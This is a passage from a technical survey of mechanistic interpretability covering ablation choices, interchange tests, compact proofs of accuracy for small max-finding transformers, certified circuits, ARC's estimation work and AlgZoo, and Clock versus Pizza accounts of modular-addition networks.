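A compiled network shows why there may be no single correct ablation. In the Tracr network that computes the share of "x" in a string, a connection from the input gives an attention head information about positions, which is the same for every string of a given length. Replacing this signal with one from another string of that length has no effect, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Both results are correct,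 because the first ablation tests whether the head needs information that varies between those strings, and the second tests whether it needs the signal at all. Similarly, replacing GPT-2's activations with their average over other prompts removes information about which name should come next but preserves the information that a name should come next. A researcher who wants the description to include the mechanism for producing a name at all needs a different ablation.

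Later work also reports scores far from 100 percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's and another whose logit difference was 7 percent of the full model's.

### Many descriptions that pass

Even if researchers agree on a test, many different descriptions may pass it perfectly. Méloux and colleagues counted 85 circuits in their small XOR network that computed XOR without error. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. The two algorithms they tested aligned with the network in 159 ways, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

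Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The tests are unusually easy to pass on these networks because, apart from a little noise, XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 ordered pairs for swaps. Many of the circuits might also fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, since Méloux and colleagues required only that the circuits produce correct outputs. So the experiment doesn't show how many descriptions would pass stricter tests in a large model.

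### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that without a limit on the complexity of the map between activations and variables, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that in every layer each possible output can be produced by some activation vector, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text.

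This can happen in the sum example if each input produces a different activation vector. A flexible map can then work out x, y and z from the vector and put x + y in one coordinate and the remaining information in others, whether or not the network ever adds x and y. After the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), the first coordinate holds 9 and the rest are unchanged. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, and it can choose activations for which the network outputs 12, so the swap succeeds because of calculations done by the map.

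The proof shows only that such a map exists. The map might be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps and tested them on new examples. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The alignments were perfect even for language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so their perfect alignments can't be evidence that they had learned the algorithm.

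Linear maps gave more informative results. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and their accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's performance. Nonlinear maps sometimes failed too. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent with every type of map. The relevant information seemed to be present, so Sutter and colleagues think the test failed because the nonlinear map was too small.

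### Activating a dormant pathway

Even a linear map can mislead, because changing the activations along a single direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

Take activations with two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. So A has the activations (1, 0), and B has (−1, 0). Now change B to match A along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2:

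1. The projections of A and B on this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2.
2. Adding √2 times the direction to B gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).
3. The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes.

The diagonal direction only appears to carry the difference between the prompts to the output. The prompts differ in a coordinate that has no effect on the output, and the effect comes from the other coordinate, which is the same for both prompts. Copying both coordinates from A would show this, because B would become (1, 0) and the output would stay the same.

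This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on what it adds. Using distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one such layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect-object task. But Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that one.

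The same effect may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit can create a new route to the desired answer. As Méloux and colleagues recount, defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its results still let people predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good answer if the goal is only to steer the model, but it doesn't show which pathway the model uses when nobody intervenes.

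### Ways to narrow the candidates

Restricting the map to linear functions removes the alignments in which a complex map, instead of the network, performs most of the computation. But there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map may miss them. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. One can run the same search on an untrained network as a control. For directions inside an MLP layer, one can also swap the layer's whole activation vector, as in the two-coordinate example, although backup heads could hide a real effect.

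More varied tests should also eliminate some candidate explanations. Repeating both names was one such test, and the search for damaging sets of heads was an early form of adversarial ablation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four gates. This may be because the network had to use its units more efficiently, so the result doesn't directly show how more varied tests would affect the number of valid explanations for a fixed network.

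If several descriptions still pass, one has to choose between them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend explanations that are simple, predict new observations, and are hard to vary, meaning that small changes make them fit worse without making them simpler. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity alone was not enough, because several candidates remained even after they chose the sparsest circuits. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

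Sun and Toneva test whether two networks use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that supposedly don't matter for the task. It then checks whether each variant's activations are closer to its original network's or the other network's, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variants should be about equally close to both, which gives a score near 1. If every variant is closer to its original, the score is 0.

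On networks that check lists of numbers, the score averaged 0.43 between the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. The low score between families agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in each. A small model could therefore stand in for a larger one that is harder to study. But making the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so an incomplete circuit could distort the score.

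### Interpreting a passed test

A description passes an intervention test when changing certain activations changes the output as the description predicts. This result covers only the inputs, replacement values and type of map used in the test. It gives evidence about the network's steps that matching outputs can't provide. It also rules out any description that predicts a different result for the same change, as the source (4, 5, 1) rules out y + z.

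How strongly a passed test supports a description depends on which rival descriptions could have failed it. Even 100 percent accuracy is weak evidence if an untrained network also reaches it. The evidence is stronger if the map between the description and the network is simple, the test inputs can distinguish the description from its main rivals, and other experiments trace the same signal through the network. Even then, the result covers only the swaps that researchers tried. Guaranteeing that the description holds for every input requires a proof from the weights.

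## Proving a description from the weights

For the three-unit maximum network, a proof from the weights needed only two cases. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues attempted such proofs for small trained transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also used the proofs to grade descriptions, because someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input.

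### A program and a theorem

The goal is to prove that a network's average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs is at least some number b. The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a theorem guaranteeing that, for any network with a given architecture, b never exceeds the true accuracy. Researchers therefore only have to rerun the program for each new network with that architecture. Nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure length in arithmetic operations.

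Two extreme programs are always available. One returns 0 without looking at the weights, which is a correct but useless lower bound on accuracy. The other runs the network on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes an enormous amount of compute. A good description leads to a program that uses far less compute than the full check and still returns a number close to the true accuracy.

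The parts of the network that a description leaves out still affect the output, so the program has to allow for the worst effect they could have. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

### How the networks find the largest number

Each network reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP layer, and a stream of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks for K = 4, starting from different random weights. The networks were right on an average of 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

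Without an MLP layer, three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns determine almost everything, apart from small corrections for position.

- The query-key table gives the attention scores. When a number in the list goes up by 1, its score goes up by 1.24 on average, almost regardless of which number comes last. The softmax turns this into a ratio, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one.
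- The output-value table copies. A number that receives all the attention raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than that of another number, on average. For numbers below about 7 the copying is less reliable, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.
- The direct table holds the effect of the last number on the logits without passing through the head. Its entries are small, with an average size of 2.5.

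The description is therefore "attend mostly to the largest number and copy it". For the list 10, 39, 40, 5, these averages give 40 about 77 percent of the attention and 39 about 22 percent, so the logit for 40 is the highest by roughly 12. In the list 39, 39, 40, 39, the three copies of 39 together get 47 percent and 40 gets 53 percent, which shrinks the lead to about 1.5. The direct table could reverse a lead that small. Lists with several numbers just below the maximum are the difficult ones for both the networks and the proofs.

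### Checking triples instead of lists

The full check for K = 4 takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and every extra number in the list makes it at least 64 times longer. A much cheaper proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. Let m be the largest number, q the last one, and c any wrong answer. Leaving positions aside, the logit of m minus the logit of c is

Σᵢ exp(S(q, tᵢ)) · [D(tᵢ, c) + d(q, c)] / Σᵢ exp(S(q, tᵢ))

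where S is the attention score, tᵢ is the number at position i, and D and d are the advantages that the output-value and direct tables give m over c. The denominator is always positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters, and the numerator has one separate term for each position. Now take all the numbers other than m and q and replace each of them with whichever one has the lowest term. The numerator can only fall. So if the network gets the resulting list right, it also gets the original right.

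For the list 10, 25, 40, 12, the program only has to check the lists 10, 10, 40, 12 and 25, 25, 40, 12. Such lists contain at most three different numbers, which can be chosen in at most 64³ (262,144) ways, however long the list is. The program also has to account for how many times the third number appears, and it assumes the worst order.

This proof guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the full check. It loses almost five percentage points because the network may fail on a list with two copies of a difficult number and still get the original list right, in which case the program can't count the original as correct.

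### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

A program can get below 64³ steps by looking only at pairs of numbers. It groups all numbers far enough below the maximum and assumes the worst copying behaviour in the group. It works out the worst effect of the direct table separately. However, the two worst cases may not be able to occur together.

Suppose f is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, while g is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Their sum is always 10, but a program that minimises f and g separately and adds the results gets 0, because it uses a different y for each. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average part of one function into the other before minimising. In the example, this gives the correct minimum of 10. In the networks, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent, with about 2²¹ operations needed either way.

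Low-rank structure in the query-key table reduces the work further. Singular value decomposition writes any table as a sum of simple products u(q) · s(t), ordered by size. In these networks, the first product has a size of about 7,800 and the next only 13, so the table is very close to a single product. In that product, u is nearly constant and s rises with t. Two lists of 64 numbers can therefore approximate the table's 4,096 entries, and they directly express the description that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is.

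Multiplying out the whole table takes on the order of v²d operations for a vocabulary of v and a stream of d numbers, while finding the leading product takes on the order of vd². With v = 64 and d = 32, that makes little difference, and the measured number of operations in the proof even rose slightly, to about 2²². The guaranteed accuracy fell only a little, to 67.5 percent. With the 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, finding the leading product would take about 65 times fewer operations than multiplying out the table. But Gross and colleagues found no such shortcut for the output-value table, so the number of operations in the whole proof still grows with v²d.

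They wrote 102 proof strategies in all: the full check, the proof with triples, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. They trained another 604 networks on longer lists, including one set of networks with a vocabulary of 128. Each row of the table shows averages over 151 networks, all with a vocabulary of 64.

| K | Full check | Proof with triples | Short proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ operations | 95.3%, 2²⁵ operations | 70.2%, 2²¹ operations |
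| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 94.1%, 2²⁶ | 70.5%, 2²² |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 91.4%, 2²⁸ | 67.4%, 2²³ |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 88.4%, 2²⁹ | 56.1%, 2²⁴ |

The full check is feasible only for K = 4. For the longer lists, Gross and colleagues used samples to estimate that the true accuracy is between 99.5 and 99.9 percent. The full check for K = 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, whereas the proof with triples finished in under two minutes.

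### Structureless errors

The query-key table is a product of four matrices. One represents the last number, two hold the query and key weights, and one represents the numbers in the list. A really short proof would approximate each matrix separately, without multiplying them out. Each approximation leaves a residue that looks like noise, and the proof needs a bound on the combined effect of the four residues.

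For one of the networks, Gross and colleagues used several methods to calculate how much the combined residue could change the difference between two attention scores.

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four residues and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply only some of them and bound the rest row by row | 7.9 |
| Multiply all four, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
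| Multiply the largest singular values of the four residues | 43 |
| Bound every step row by row, without multiplying any matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four residues | 2,732 |

On the same scale, neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the true value of 1.85 can't reverse the order of any two scores. With a limit of 43, a proof can guarantee the order only for numbers at least seven apart. A limit of 2,732 is more than the difference between 0 and 63, so a proof that uses it can't guarantee the order of any two numbers.

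The large limits come from assuming that each matrix stretches its input as much as it can, in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but proving that it doesn't requires either multiplying the matrices, which the proof was meant to avoid, or finding a reason in the network's structure, and Gross and colleagues know of none. They call such leftover noise structureless errors, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why it stays small.

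Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could build a compact proof for a deeper network from crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that describe several layers at once. At each layer, the limit on the error is

new limit = K · old limit + error added by the layer

where K is now the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds only 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10. The outline bounds the error that a layer adds by treating features one at a time, so the hard part is what happens when several features affect the same MLP unit. It also cites a case where a more detailed description gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof, in networks trained on group multiplication.

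### Circuits certified with a verifier

A less ambitious approach is to prove that a circuit agrees with its network near chosen inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for image classifiers using α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier like Marabou.

1. They copy the circuit and set everything outside it to zero.
2. They feed the same input to the copy and to the full network.
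3. The verifier tries to prove that the logits of the two never differ by more than a fixed tolerance, for any input in a small region around each sample image.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing its parts one by one. It removes a part only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with a check on sample inputs instead of a proof, and measured how often the resulting circuits agreed with the network throughout the region.

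| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 parts | 19.2 parts | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

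The certified circuits all held, as the method guarantees. Sampling took less than half a second per circuit, but on every dataset, more than half of the circuits it produced failed, even though they had agreed with the network on the samples. Adding a few parts to a failed circuit was usually enough to fix it.

Hadad and colleagues also address the problem that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation. They keep the sample image fixed and let the activations outside the circuit take any values they could take for inputs in a region. Circuits chosen by setting the outside activations to zero or to their averages passed this test 33 to 63 percent of the time. The certified circuits passed by construction, though the proofs for CIFAR-10 took an hour and a half each.

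Removing parts one at a time can still leave unnecessary ones. Suppose a network XORs six signals: x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Equal signals cancel, so the output is x₂. The first three signals form a valid circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves x₂, which is still correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts never breaks a valid circuit, and they give conditions on the two regions under which that holds. Even then, the search may not find the smallest valid circuit.

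These certificates cover infinitely many inputs, but only near the samples. They also don't include a description in words or code, so a circuit with 19 filters may agree perfectly with its network while nobody knows what the filters compute.

### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Circuit searches start from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and often return a different circuit when a few examples change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides another kind of certificate, which guarantees that the choice of parts is stable under such changes.

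The method runs an existing search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with a probability of, say, 60 percent. It keeps a part of the network if more than 95 percent of the runs include it. Replacing one example doesn't affect the 60 percent of subsets that leave it out, so the share of runs that include a part can change by at most 40 percentage points. A part included in 95 percent of the runs would therefore still be included in at least 55 percent, which is a majority but may be below the 95 percent cutoff. Because the subsets are a random sample, the guarantee of a majority holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

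With these settings, the certificate covers one changed example. With larger sets of examples, it can cover more changed examples, up to 59 in the experiments. Unlike a verifier, the method works on ordinary models, including GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit had 58 percent fewer connections than the circuit from the standard search, and both answered every prompt correctly.

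The certificate doesn't cover whether a circuit agrees with the network, and on images the two often disagree. Anani and colleagues report as a success that their circuits classify images better than the full network does. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify, the network is right 7 percent of the time and the circuits 94 percent, so they must disagree on at least 87 percent of the images. The test also gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score perfectly. The circuit's parts may well be relevant to crocodiles, but its accuracy doesn't show that it describes how the network recognises them.

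### Estimates that need not be proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, has mostly stopped requiring a guarantee. It looks instead for mechanistic estimates, which are calculated from the weights, as a proof is, but may treat whatever is left unexplained as random. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1 add up to 10 in the worst case, but typically to about 1 if their signs are independent.

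ARC judges estimates that come without a guarantee by comparing them with random sampling. If a network is right 95 percent of the time, 10,000 random inputs give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least as accurate, on average over many similar networks, with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do this, given suitable advice about the network.

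Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found such a method for networks with random weights. It follows the distribution of activations through the layers instead of individual inputs. For example, if a unit's weighted sum has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output after the rectifier is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this average to within 0.01 by sampling takes about 3,400 samples. The method tracks each unit's mean and how the units vary together. Versions that use more compute also track how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

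For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method needed 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling to reach the same error. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did particularly well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 percent. The same amount of sampling would nearly always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

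These results depend on the weights being random. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so residues that would cancel in a random network may add up in a trained one, making the estimate wrong without warning. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and adversarially designed networks as open problems.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each. The ones ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

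The smallest of these has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. By studying it, ARC constructed a version that is always right. It has two hidden units, which are 0 at the start and change as follows when the network reads x:

h₁ ← ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)

h₂ ← ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

After the first number, x₀, the difference h₁ − h₂ equals x₀. After the second number, x₁, the units hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and whichever is positive shows which number is smaller.

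The trained network does nearly the same. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, only which coefficient is larger matters. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal, and they differ by about one part in 2¹¹. This puts the network's dividing line at a tiny angle to the correct one, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π · 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to that. Estimating the rate as closely by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

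ARC also has a criterion for full understanding, called surprise accounting. It assigns a number of bits to each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on, based on how unlikely that fact would be by chance. For the ten-weight network, the total is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for the two near-equalities. An explanation is complete if its total, including any remaining surprise about the accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC considers 40 bits of selection plausible for this network, but doesn't measure it independently.

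A network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten its analysis, which was then roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

The next one has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. Two of its units approximately follow the rules

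u ← ReLU(u + v)

v ← ReLU(x − u − v)

so that u + v is always the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. For the inputs 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, the pair (u, v) goes from (0, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.5) to (0.8, 0). This is the identity behind the three-unit maximum network again. Three more units use the pair to work out the largest number with one position left out. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but that network has 22 units and its parts don't correspond to most of the trained network's units. The other 11 units of the trained network are densely connected, and ARC had no good description of them in January 2026. It had no estimate of the accuracy that could compete with sampling either, and called finding one for most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major research breakthrough.

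### When a proof fails

Gross and colleagues tend to see a weak bound as a sign that the description reflects an incomplete understanding of the network, and their data give this view some support. Among proofs that replace the query-key table with a single product, bounds were tighter for networks whose table was close to such a product. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 22 to 42 percent of the variation in the bounds, depending on the setting.

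But the guaranteed accuracy also depends on the proof technique. Moving an average from one function to another doubled it without adding anything to the description. The difference was even larger for the direct table. When the proof approximated the table with a single product and used singular values to limit the residue, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003 percent. A better inequality for the same residue raised this to 63.3 percent, with the same description and the same networks. Anyone who had tried only the cruder inequality might have concluded that the description was worthless.

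Where practical, measuring the residue directly shows whether a failure comes from the description or the proof. In the query-key table, the residue changed scores by at most 1.85, while the crudest method gave an upper bound of 2,732, so that failure was due to the proof. If the residue had changed scores by as much as 50, the description would have left out something important. In ARC's 432-weight network, the description is incomplete because it covers only 5 of the 16 units. But ARC also hasn't worked out how the approximation errors in those five units build up, so describing the remaining 11 might still not be enough for a good estimate.

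A tight bound counts in a description's favour only when the proof is also short, because the full check gives a perfect bound without any description. The theorem is also only about accuracy. The proof with triples shows that the networks get at least 95.3 percent of lists right on average, but it doesn't explain the mistakes they make.

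## Modular addition and group multiplication, described and redescribed

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly described one family of tiny networks, and most of the new descriptions correct an earlier one. The networks do modular addition. Given a and b, they output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock adds hours with a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

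### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. It has four attention heads, 512 hidden MLP units and no layer norm. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

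The algorithm they read from the weights treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
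 cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1, because w(a + b − c) is then zero or a whole number of turns. Every other answer scores less.

On a clock with k = 1, w is 30°. The numbers 10 and 3 become the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and step 2 gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. So the answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

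With a modulus of 113 and a single frequency, some wrong answers score only 0.002 less than the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

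Much of the evidence comes directly from the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network use five of them. The weights from the MLP units to the logits are almost exactly a combination of ten patterns, the cosine and sine of wc at each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the MLP activations onto the ten matching directions, each projection was close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation.

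They also ran ablations and measured the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The original loss was 0.00000024. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing.

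Nanda and colleagues also used the description to study training. They tracked the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network and found that the algorithm formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Performance on those pairs improved suddenly afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

But Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the network carries out step 2. The formulas require products of cosines, and rectifiers don't multiply. The paper fitted the activations of most MLP units with polynomials in sines and cosines, without deriving how the units produce them. The ablations couldn't reveal this either, because the logits are very nearly a linear function of the MLP activations. If the logits have the form cos(w(a + b − c)), the activations must contain cos(w(a + b)) however the network computes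 it, and removing that term must destroy the answer.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks avoid most of the multiplication. They named the algorithm described above "the Clock" and compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, which can multiply because the fractions of attention depend on the inputs and scale what the head copies. The other has constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings.

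Adding them and dividing by 2 gives the midpoint between the two points on the circle. Its horizontal coordinate is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the vertical one is the same with sin(w(a + b)/2) as the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum or, if the first factor is negative, directly opposite. On the clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, since 390° is a full turn plus 30°.

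A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza, because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints in the same pair of opposite slices. Its scores are

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness when two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On the clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so every answer scores 0 for both pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.03 for numbers 29 apart at frequency 1. Other frequencies put different pairs opposite each other, so a network can compensate by using several frequencies.

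Two measures separated the networks:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry: does changing either embedding affect a logit in the same way? | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance: how little does the right answer's logit depend on a − b? | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The 99 percent symmetry is weak evidence for the Pizza, since constant attention treats the two embeddings alike and makes the symmetry almost inevitable. The dependence on a − b is more informative. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Accuracy fell to 33 percent overall and to zero at certain values of a − b, as one would expect from the extra factor in the Pizza formula.

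Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measures went from indicating Pizza to indicating Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to make the switch. But only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of deeper ones, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. They left analyzing the rest for later, so the two algorithms together described only a minority of the networks.

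### How rectifiers double an angle

Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling by running the MLP layer on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the weights produce it, again for a network with constant attention and a modulus of 59.

Nearly every MLP unit works mainly at one frequency. Such a unit is most active when the midpoint lies in its preferred direction φ, and its output weights push the result towards the direction 2φ. The units' preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Five units are enough to show the effect. Suppose the midpoint is at 15° and, for simplicity, at distance 1 from the centre.

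| Preferred direction | Activation | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.97 | 0° |
| 72° | 0.54 | 144° |
| 144° | 0 | 288° |
| 216° | 0 | 72° |
| 288° | 0.05 | 216° |

The outputs, each weighted by its activation, sum to a vector at 31°, close to the correct 30°. A midpoint at 195° activates the other two units instead, and the sum is again at 31°.

With more and more units, the sum approaches an integral. If the midpoint is at angle t, the score of answer c is proportional to

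∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(wc − 2t)

where φ runs over a full turn. Since 2t is the angle of the sum, this is the score the algorithm needs. Each unit contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve, so the MLP layer performs numerical integration.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights to calculate an upper bound on the error without running all the inputs, but this bound was much looser, at 48 to 70 percent. The calculation can't account for gaps and overlaps between rectangles that cancel out, a known difficulty with compact proofs.

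In 100 of the 151 networks trained, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output directions closely followed twice the preferred directions at every important frequency. The description therefore fits many of the networks well, but not all.

### Pizza steps with Clock scores

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted their main network's logits better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98 percent of the variation compared with 86 percent. The Clock formula was still the wrong description, because the network's constant attention can't do the multiplication of inputs that the Clock algorithm requires.

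The cause was a weaker response at twice each unit's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the scores. When a and b are opposite each other, −cos(w(a − b)) is 1, so the term helps exactly where the Pizza is weakest. If it has half the weight of the main term, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos(w(a − b))

which always lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The scores then depend much less on a − b, as in the Clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles at the doubled frequencies too, but thought that they contributed little to the final answers.

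This weakens one argument for the original description. Nanda and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 95 percent of the variation in their network's logits. Their network has ordinary attention, so it may still use different steps from Yip's networks, but the formula's fit can't show that it does.

### Is there one algorithm behind the variants?

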